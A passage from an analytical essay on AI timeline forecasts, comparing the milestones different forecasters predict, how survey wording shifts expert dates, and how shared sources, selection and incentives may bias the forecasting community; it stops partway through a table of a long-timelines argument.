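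The forecasts moved back towards earlier dates in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his required horizon by about 1.6 doublings, which shortens the forecast by around seven months at 4.5 months per doubling. If METR's November estimate of the research speedup is right, the new model had been too slow on this point. The forecasters' probabilities for automating all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so some of their medians for that milestone fall before 2028 and others after it.

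The original model could therefore still be roughly right about 2027. But this wouldn't show that time horizons bend upwards at 15 minutes, since research speedups could produce the same date without that bend.

### How much came from the curve?

The curve had a large effect on the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland said in an early reply to titotal that the revised model of May 2025 gave more than a 10% chance without it. With it, the revised versions gave roughly 25–40%. The original model gave a higher probability still, because of the bug and because it made too little allowance for research getting harder.

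*Timelines Forecast* listed both the curve's weight and the 10% in a table, so the curve wasn't hidden in the sense this report uses. But a reader would have struggled to see that nearly half the runs were therefore heading for infinity within a few years. The bug was hidden from everyone, including Lifland. The charge that the model built in an early date is therefore largely fair for 2027, although much of this was accidental. Lifland and Jurkovic also didn't simply adopt the model's answers. In April 2025, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

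The assumption that doubling times shrink matters much less over ten years. If the doubling time stayed at METR's slower figure of seven months and AI did not speed up research, reaching Lifland's ten-year horizon would take about nine and a half years, and reaching a one-month horizon would take less than five and a half. A critic can therefore reject shrinking doubling times and still get a superhuman coder within a decade from most of the other assumptions.

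Those assumptions are that the trend continues far beyond any task METR has tested, and that an AI with a long enough horizon can replace a company's engineers. All three curves rise forever, though the slowest takes 14 years to reach Lifland's median requirement. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the trend stalls before AI reaches that requirement should multiply the model's ten-year probability by about 0.7. Running more simulations with the same three curves would not reveal the need for this correction.

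## Do the milestones being forecast lower the bar?

The rest of the world might look much the same on the day a program appeared that could replace an AI company's engineers. Critics of short timelines complain that forecasters choose milestones like this one, which AI may reach fairly soon, and that readers then treat the predicted date as a forecast of TAI.

Toby Ord makes this slip, although he is more careful with definitions than most. In Forethought, he promises to show which definition each forecaster uses, and he correctly labels Kokotajlo's curve as a forecast of expert-level AI. He later writes that the curve implies "a 28% chance transformative AI will happen during the current presidential term". But by Ord's own definition, transformative AI must also be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

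Kokotajlo may expect expert-level AI to transform the world almost immediately. His curve gives expert-level AI a 76% chance of arriving by January 2037. If it then takes four years to transform the world, the chance of a transformed world by that date is 63%, and if it takes eight years, the chance is 28%.

### Seven milestones

The forecasting site Metaculus hosts two popular questions about AGI, and its July 2026 question list gives the median answer to each. The table lists the milestones in these questions alongside those that individual forecasters have used, ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

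| Milestone | What AI has to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" (Metaculus) | Pass an older kind of Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school maths exam and explore an old Atari game | Median August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" (Metaculus) | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve programming problems from job interviews | Median October 2032 |
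| Automated coder | Do all the coding at a leading AI company | Lifland's median was mid-2032 at the end of 2025; his November 2026 forecast implies 2027 |
| Remote work | Replace 99% of current fully remote jobs | Kokotajlo's median was 2027, as of 2023; Erdil's for all remote work is 2045 |
| PASTA | Automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology | Karnofsky, in 2021: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 |
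| Ord's TAI | Be able to take over the world if misaligned, and be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Cotra's TAI | Change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with the economy growing about ten times as fast as now | Median about 2040, as of 2022 |

The order is approximate. An automated coder might be very bad at assembling a model car, for example, so it would fall below the second Metaculus milestone in that respect but exceed it in another. But the top and bottom rows are very far apart. A team could meet every condition for weakly general AI without changing anything outside its laboratory.

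The dates don't get steadily later down the table, because different people made the forecasts in different years. The gap between Karnofsky's 2060 and Cotra's 2040 therefore doesn't show that automating science is harder than transforming the economy. The two Metaculus forecasts are easier to compare, since about 1,800 people had answered one question and 1,900 the other by the same month. The forecast date for the more demanding milestone is about four years later.

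In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she now had a more specific and somewhat lower bar for TAI in mind. She thought that AI good enough to speed up AI research could bring about the rest of the transformation. Critics complain about this kind of change, but she disclosed it, so readers who doubt that the rest would follow can adjust her forecast for it.

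### Every task or every occupation?

The strongest evidence that question wording affects forecast dates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to its *FAQ* on the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote individually to everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading venues. That was about 20,000 people, and 2,778 of them replied. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. Each participant saw a random selection of questions, so the groups who answered different versions should have held similar views on average.

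In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. One group of 1,714 researchers predicted when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other group, of 774, predicted when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The survey told both groups to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

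An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The second date therefore shouldn't be later than the first. In 2023 it was 69 years later, and the other surveys found gaps of a similar size:

| Survey | Every task, median | Every occupation, median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
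| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 figures come from a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on. The answers were also nearly two years old when published, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the models of 2025 and 2026.

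Nobody knows what causes the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives the natural explanation that automating every occupation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's instructions explicitly exclude deployment, so this explanation can be right only if respondents ignored that instruction, which is possible.

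Grace and colleagues point to two other differences between the versions. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group, before reaching the main question, had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Looking for the job that is hardest to automate probably made people think of obstacles. That seems a better explanation than the assumption about science, which could hardly account for a 69-year gap.

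### What the wording does to the next decade

The medians are all well beyond the next ten years, so they don't directly show what happens to the near-term probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the individual answers from 2023. Half the participants had given probabilities for fixed periods, which makes it easy to compare the two wordings:

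| Chance that machines can do it | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Within ten years, median answer | 10% | 0% |
| Within ten years, average answer | 18% | 6% |
| Within twenty years, median answer | 30% | 2% |
| Within twenty years, average answer | 35% | 12% |

At least half of the researchers who answered about occupations gave a probability of zero for the first ten years. The averages are higher because a minority gave large probabilities, which also happens when someone averages the forecasts of a few experts. Whether you use the median or the mean, the question's wording changes the near-term probability by a factor of three or more.

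The other half of the participants gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. For machines that can do every task, this group put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed periods put it 34 years away. So the way a question is asked can double the forecast time even when the milestone stays the same.

People who cite the survey mostly use the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Seven articles is a small sample, but if the dates in those six were chosen by coin toss, the chance of all six giving the earlier one would be only 1 in 64.

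He therefore combines both sets of answers into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. This would stop people from quoting whichever date they like. The combined forecast is still a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, and he is only moderately confident that it improves on reporting them separately. He also took the median of the researchers' curves, which tends to give lower early probabilities than the average used in earlier analyses. He has very little confidence that the median is better.

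Asking about tasks in the survey didn't lower the bar, because doing every task is at least as hard as doing every occupation. The gap between the forecasts, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, shows that many researchers have no settled view of when AI will match people, and that a modest change in the question can produce either date. Critics who prefer 2116 and proponents who prefer 2047 both need a reason to think their date is closer to the truth.

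### Borrowing a forecast of something else

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* shows what happens when someone combines forecasts of different milestones. His own forecast is for PASTA, AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Three of the sources he drew on gave probabilities by date, but none of them forecast PASTA:

- AI researchers gave machines about a 20% chance of being able to do every task by 2036.
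- Cotra's report gave her version of TAI more than a 10% chance by then.
- Davidson's report gave AGI 8%.

Karnofsky noted that all three milestones were at least as demanding as PASTA, so the figures should if anything be too low for PASTA, but he didn't think this was a major issue. In 2022, a red team reviewing his post for flaws asked him to justify that view, because PASTA might arrive significantly sooner than the other milestones. The reviewers also wanted a more concrete definition, but otherwise found his numbers reasonable. When they fitted curves to the three sources, the probabilities for 2036 ranged from 8% to 25%, which fits his "more than 10%".

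Mixing milestones made this forecast later, because Karnofsky used dates for hard milestones as evidence about an easier one. The critics describe the opposite. The risk of an early bias comes at the next step, where he treats PASTA as powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He has argued for that at length, and it may be true. But new discoveries have to get through factories, clinical trials and governments before they change most people's lives, so that future may come later than PASTA.

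### Has AGI already arrived?

An article in the journal *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the best existing AI systems should already count as AGI. In Forethought, Ord replies that he would set the bar a bit higher but agrees that the question is now debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from the valley, but once they reach the first mist they can't agree on whether they are inside it. On this view, the term "AGI" is useful for planning while AGI is still far off and becomes less useful as AI approaches it.

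A small poll from October 2026 found the same confusion. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks unlike those it trained on, at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. Yet 52% thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to put much weight on, but the researchers clearly applied the same definition in very different ways.

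The most public dispute concerned OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era. Astra had also done extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. No model had scored above 1% when the test came out in March.

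The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the puzzles) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation considers the lower score the fair comparison with other models, and said it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

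A forecast in March that AI would solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 within the year would have looked bold and turned out to be right, at least by the higher score. But that success wouldn't have shown when AI would transform the economy, which in autumn 2026 was growing at nowhere near ten times its usual rate. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), OpenAI's new model, GPT-6, also failed some of the company's own research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

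"AI passes the test" and "AI transforms the world" therefore need separate forecasts. Transformation may still follow, and a delay of a few years would be unremarkable, since electric motors took decades to change factories.

### Some bars have gone up

Proponents can reply that forecasters haven't generally made their milestones easier. In 2023 Kokotajlo was forecasting AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord now uses Kokotajlo's curve for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is more than almost any remote worker can do. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys experts about a demanding version of AGI.

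The dates for easy milestones don't always get closer as AI improves, either. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, although AI got much better over that period. This may be partly because the question can't resolve until somebody runs an old-fashioned Turing test and an Atari experiment, and AI companies have little reason to do so. The median for the more demanding question seems to have moved later too. In 2025, Metaculus's median for AGI was 2031, according to Grace and colleagues. If that figure is for the same question, the median was at least a year later by July 2026.

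In their own surveys, researchers' forecasts moved later between 2016 and 2023 for 15 of the 18 specific tasks included both times, while the forecast for machines that can do every task moved 14 years earlier. If researchers gave early dates for human-level AI because easy milestones excited them, we would expect their dates for those milestones to have moved earlier too.

### When the lower milestone is the one that matters

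A better reply is that some lower milestones matter more than the high ones. Someone who worries about losing control of AI, or about one company getting far ahead of everyone else, should care about when AI can do AI research. By the time economic growth has visibly changed, it may be too late to do much about either.

There are also specific reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that the work is mostly digital, that success is often easy to measure, and that AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do this work. The companies also have a strong commercial motive to automate it.

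AI companies have already handed a lot of their work over to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. On a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, Anthropic puts more than 90% of its research and development at or above the "AI collaborates" level.

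These figures are good evidence that the automated coder is getting close, but weaker evidence about the milestones further down the table. They are also easy to misread in the way critics warn about. An AI that writes 90% of a company's code is not an automated coder if engineers still have to decide what to build and fix what goes wrong, and collaboration is two levels below full autonomy on Anthropic's scale.

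A forecaster who goes from predicting research automation to predicting a transformed world needs to estimate the time between the two. Researchers gave such an estimate in the 2023 survey, where Grace and colleagues asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked how likely it was that global technological progress would then speed up dramatically. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

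Suppose a forecaster accepts those answers and gives such machines a 30% chance of arriving in the next ten years, with each year equally likely. If the chance that a dramatic speed-up has occurred rises steadily between the second and thirtieth years after they arrive, the probability of one within the same ten years is only about 7%. Proponents would say this is too low because science could speed up well before machines can do every task, perhaps starting with AI research. They may be right, but then the near-term probability of TAI depends on how quickly an automated AI company would change everything outside it, which can't be inferred from a date for the automated coder.

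## Does it matter that the forecasters already expected AI soon?

A fairly small group of people wrote most of the well-known work on AI timelines, and many of them have funded, advised or reviewed one another. Critics say they took up the subject because they already expected AI soon. If so, their agreement gives an outsider less evidence than it seems to.

The forecasters' earlier belief that AI would come soon can't show that any of their models is wrong, because a biased person can still make a sound argument. But most readers rely on the forecasters instead of checking the arguments, so it matters how the forecasters came to their views.

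### Where the forecasts came from

Cotra and Davidson both wrote their reports at Open Philanthropy while Karnofsky was running it. When Karnofsky published his own timelines in 2021, he summarised the evidence in a table of nine in-depth pieces. The red team that reviewed his post in 2022 pointed out that six of the nine were Open Philanthropy analyses. Cotra's and Davidson's reports were two of the three pieces that gave probabilities by year. Karnofsky had disclosed the connection. The red team found his sources reasonably representative, though it wanted him to consider more outside sources.

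In 2016, before Cotra's or Davidson's report existed, Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of TAI within twenty years, or by 2036. In 2021, with both reports finished, he gave more than 10% by then. The reports may have confirmed a good guess, but they would have been just as consistent with an initial guess of 3%, because Cotra thought anything from 2% to 45% could be defensible for that date and Davidson's estimates ran from 1% to 18%.

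He also said in 2016 that he had been influenced by the technical advisers he had talked to most, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were close friends he had met through the charity evaluator GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He warned that they were fairly junior and not a representative sample of researchers, and that relying heavily on their thinking was risky. Amodei now runs Anthropic and has one of the earliest forecasts in Ord's essay.

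The team behind *AI 2027* had similar backgrounds. One member had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another had been an AI policy fellow, according to the team's description of itself, which was read out on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast critical of claims about AI. For years, Kokotajlo had expected AGI to arrive early. He remembers going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030.

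Epoch AI fits the pattern less well. Open Philanthropy has funded it too, but Erdil's median is 2045, and in 2025 a former Epoch researcher said on the group's video channel that AGI was 30 to 40 years away. Davidson's reviewers also included outsiders such as Hanson, Hájek and Strasser.

### Do people join because they expect AI soon?

People's forecasts depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as how optimistic they are in general. If optimists are more likely to go into AI, the field will be more optimistic than a random group of people who had learned the same facts.

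AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looks for this effect in a collection of public predictions. The median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AGI researchers made 13 of the 29 predictions from the two groups since 2000. If the two groups' averages also differ by twenty years, including those 13 predictions makes the overall average about nine years earlier.

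AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner than others do because they know more about it, rather than because of bias. Wishful thinking could also produce this gap without any selection. AI Impacts therefore treats two decades as roughly the most that selection could explain here.

A selected group can also be right, because the people who join a field are often those who noticed something early. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page, describes a survey at an AGI conference in August 2011, where nearly half of the 60 participants expected AGI before 2030. Few groups would be more inclined to believe in AGI, yet 2030 is now Kokotajlo's median and the median Crox got from Davidson's corrected model.

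What a forecaster already expected matters only where the forecast depends on personal judgement. Davidson chose the weights for calendar years, researcher-years and compute by intuition, so readers have reason to ask when he already expected AI. Crox took his corrected growth rates from data, and readers can check those without knowing his expectations.

Nuño Sempere, the forecaster who questioned the evolution anchor, made the related point that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AGI is near and dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into the other side. Suppose there are ten arguments for early AGI and ten equally good ones for late AGI. If people have found eight of the arguments for early AGI but only two of those for late AGI, a reader who reads everything in print will conclude that AGI is near.

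One reply is that academia rewards researchers for exposing the limits of AI systems, and that hours of work matter more than whether there is an organised community. This is partly right, but researchers who show that language models fail at some kind of reasoning rarely say what the failure implies for AI in 2035. Someone still has to turn the finding into an argument about when AGI will arrive, and few of the people who do that expect it to arrive late.

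Hiring can strengthen the selection of forecasters who already expect AI soon. After some of Epoch's former staff founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, one participant in a forum discussion wanted Epoch to hire people who wouldn't leave to profit from speeding up AI. A critic objected that if an organization hires only people committed to short timelines, their forecasts will repeat the view they were hired for. The participant denied wanting this and suggested hiring people with a range of views who accept rules about conflicts of interest. The critic thought that rules strong enough to work would still deter anyone who didn't share the community's outlook.

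That probably overstates the problem, since someone can expect AGI in 2060 and still think it wrong to speed it up. But an applicant who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to accept such rules, and probably has long timelines too.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* complains more harshly that the people who keep predicting AGI soon seem insular and closed even to gentle criticism. This is one critic's impression, and it doesn't fit everyone. Lifland answered titotal's critique at length and fixed the bug in the model, and much of the best criticism of these forecasts appeared on the community's own forums.

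### One report, many forecasts

Even if nobody joined the field because of their views on timelines, experts could still agree because they were following each other. Suppose ten forecasters are each typically wrong by ten years. If their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel out, and the average forecast will typically be wrong by only about three years. If all ten follow one report, the average will still typically be wrong by ten years.

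Most cases fall in between. If r is the share of the variance in the errors that comes from a common source, then n forecasts are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Share of the variance from a common source | Ten forecasts are worth | A hundred forecasts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

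When most of the error is shared, adding ninety more forecasts achieves almost nothing.

Nobody has measured r for AI timelines, but there are signs that it isn't small. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which Open Philanthropy also funded, based the TAI timeline it gave readers mainly on Cotra's report, Davidson's report and a survey of researchers. Kokotajlo thought people were wrong to average Cotra's model with other methods, and that everyone's timelines should instead be variations on her model, adjusted for anything she had left out.

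His reason was that the model is flexible enough to represent many different views. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for example, can enter a much higher compute requirement. But when two people use the same model and one gets 2030 while the other gets 2050, the difference comes from the inputs. Yudkowsky asked Kokotajlo why he didn't admit that the intuition came first and the inputs followed. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed, though, that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said that intuition is still central to his own forecasts.

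Secrecy makes shared sources harder to detect. One person recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential, because they feared others would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If listeners repeat such a conclusion without the reasons, nobody else can tell whether the people who believe it have separate reasons or the same one. A participant in another discussion proposed a sensible compromise, which is for forecasters to publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of the forecast depends on reasons they won't share.

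### Who gains from an early date?

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people were under pressure to say AGI was near, and called the result a scam. An AI company can raise more money if its product seems about to change the world, and a safety organisation can raise more if the danger seems close. She also objected to keeping the reasons for short timelines secret. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected something like AGI within ten years, as evidence that the belief had spread well beyond a few enthusiasts.

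Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam", since most people with biased reasons honestly believe what they say. Most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, so they had nothing to sell. He also thought she could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party.

But nonprofits have incentives too. One participant in the discussion pointed out that think tanks and universities sell advice, which is in high demand when a technology brings great opportunities and dangers.

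Other participants thought that AI researchers were instead under pressure not to predict AGI soon. In 2019 most prominent researchers said AGI was far off, and many worried that a burst of excitement would end in disappointment and lost funding, as it had before. Open Philanthropy (2016) offers historical support for this view, finding that after about 1973 few experts discussed the possibility of human-level AI in the medium term, partly because the field's earlier optimism had failed so badly. One participant who had worried about hype in 2019 wrote six years later that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact.

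Each forecaster's incentives have to be considered separately. Amodei's company raises billions from investors who hope he is right, which is a good reason to discount his predicted date if he doesn't give his evidence. Cotra had no product to sell, and she deliberately assumed slower algorithmic progress than her main source showed. The founders of Mechanize seem to gain from early dates, but they have argued for later dates than most people in the debate.

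### Was Open Philanthropy biased towards late dates?

In 2025 Yudkowsky made nearly the opposite accusation. He described Open Philanthropy's position as a median forecast for AI more than thirty years away and less than a 10% chance of ruin from it. He asked whether anyone there who expected AI sooner or thought it more dangerous had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and whether the organisation had ever put its reputation behind such views. He blamed Open Philanthropy more than Cotra for the influence of her report, because an organisation chooses whose work to sponsor and promote.

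Yudkowsky also mentioned a contest for essays that challenged Open Philanthropy's views. He said that all the prize money went, predictably, to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. A cautious institution can appear open to criticism by rewarding critics who want it to be even more cautious.

People who knew the organisation from the inside disputed this. One said that many of its staff had median AI timelines under thirty years and thought the risk was above 10%. The same person had the impression that most of its AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, partly because staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. Another had helped build Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published two months after ChatGPT's release. The model's basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, so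 the later publication date doesn't show that anyone was holding back an early forecast until it became respectable.

Yudkowsky is right about the published medians, which were 2050 for Cotra and about 2060 for Karnofsky. But since 2016 Karnofsky had publicly treated AI within twenty years as a serious possibility, and Cotra's published range also included earlier dates. Their private beliefs are harder to establish, because the evidence is people's memories of what they and their colleagues thought years earlier, and most of the people remembering have a side in the argument.

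Yudkowsky's critics also pointed to his own record. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, but in December 2022 he guessed that AGI would still take surprisingly long. One critic thought AI capable of destroying humanity was about as likely as not to arrive after 2037, in which case Cotra's explicit forecast would look better than Yudkowsky's implied dates. Yudkowsky answered that admitting ignorance is better than publishing a detailed calculation whose premises are clearly false.

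Some defenders of short timelines argue that the rest of the world is biased towards late dates because people are afraid of sounding like cranks. One of them suspected that this bias is stronger overall than the community's bias towards early dates, but preferred to judge the arguments directly rather than guess which bias was larger. Karnofsky and Cotra, for example, both said they moved their own forecasts later because the claim that AI would arrive soon was so strange.

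### Specialists against superforecasters

A better test compares specialists with people who didn't choose AI as a subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars, usually over short periods. Over four months they forecast a long list of risks and tried to persuade each other.

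The AI experts and the superforecasters ended up far apart on AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

Some of the shorter-range questions now have answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts:

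| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition maths | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

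The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated how fast progress would be, but the experts were closer every time. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost only $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, while Cotra had predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025.

The four results shouldn't count as four separate pieces of evidence for the experts, because if AI improves faster than expected, it will probably do better than expected on several tests at once. If you start out trusting both groups equally and multiply the ratios from all four rows, the odds come to 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If you instead treat the whole table as one surprise and use the average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, the odds are about 2.5 to 1, which raises your trust in the experts from 50% to 72%.

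On the climate questions, experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the cost of green hydrogen. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which is what selection would produce, but they happened to be more accurate only about AI.

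The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers. Accuracy on those questions was also almost unrelated to people's views on the long-term risks, so we can't use the results to decide which group to believe about 2100.

For dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would answer, and the people who did this best tended to give lower risks. This may not mean that better forecasters worry less. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

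Skill at forecasting doesn't settle the matter either. In the discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a participant noted a large gap between the forecasts of these superforecasters and those of Samotsvety, another group with a strong record. Lifland, a prominent author of short timelines, and Sempere, one of the better-known critics of such timelines, have both been members of Samotsvety.

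When the tournament's results came out in July 2023, Alexander suggested that many of the participants were new to the arguments about AI and hadn't had time to absorb them. A second project, which the Forecasting Research Institute had run that spring, helps to test this. It brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* explains that the worried participants had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

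By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly moved closer together. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three gave the public and political reaction to GPT-4 as the reason.

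The two groups mostly agreed that powerful AI would arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the worried group. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast interviews, also finds that prominent AI optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about causes and predictions rather than morals. Evidence could therefore change people's minds in principle, although eight weeks of discussion didn't.

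In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also asked participants which events before 2030 would change their minds most. For both groups, one of the most informative was whether their own peers changed their minds. This could be conformity, but the researchers think it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. That is a sensible way to learn, but it also means that forecasters who trust each other will tend to make the same mistakes.

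### Counting experts in a wide forecast

Ord's first reason for a wide distribution is that well-informed peers still disagree. To use this argument, a forecaster has to decide who counts as a peer. The obvious candidates are people who have studied AI timelines carefully, but few people do that unless they already think AI might matter soon. The peers' forecasts may therefore be skewed towards early dates even before the forecaster decides how much weight to give each one.

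Counting people instead of independent sources can make this much worse. Suppose ten people forecast the chance of TAI in the next decade. Eight follow one report and give 40%, and two work separately and give 5%. The average of the ten forecasts is 33%. If you count the report once, the average of the three sources is 17%.

The correction can also raise the average. If the eight instead follow a report that gives 10%, as Cotra's did for 2031, and the two independent forecasters give 40%, then counting the report once moves the average from 16% to 30%. If Yudkowsky is right about Cotra's influence, this case is closer to what happened before 2022. Deference gives extra weight to whichever report became popular, whether its dates are early or late.

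Shared sources also make experts look more certain than they should be. Two of the three views that Ord suggested mixing were Kokotajlo's and Cotra's, and Kokotajlo describes his work as building on hers. The gap between their forecasts shows how much the inputs matter, but not how likely the framework itself is to be wrong. If TAI requires something besides enough compute, both forecasts are too early.

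Ord's conclusion that forecasts should be wide therefore still holds despite the criticism, and the true uncertainty is probably wider than the range of published expert views. But much of what those views leave out is probably on the late side, because people who expect AI to take a century rarely write reports about when it will arrive. AI's progress since 2022 surprised the specialists less than it surprised superforecasters. That justifies giving the specialists some extra trust and keeping their early dates in the mixture, but not counting each member of the circle separately.

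## Do long-timeline forecasts rest on hidden assumptions too?

Forecasts of late arrival also need premises, including some already discussed. Counting calendar years from 1956 limits the chance of AGI in the next decade to 12.5% before considering any evidence about AI systems, and Cotra's caution about algorithms made her forecast later than her data suggested. To test whether such a premise is a hidden assumption, we can again check whether it changes the probability much, whether a reader could find it, whether it has independent support, and whether it makes the date earlier or later.

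### Ten steps to 0.4%

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest whose judges gave AGI between a 10% and a 45% chance of arriving by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that these estimates were too high. Both had relevant experience. Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting competitions.

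They list ten things that have to happen and estimate the chance of each by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones happen:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
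| Regulation doesn't cause a fatal delay | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause one, for example by warning people to stop | 90% |
| War doesn't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't | 95% |

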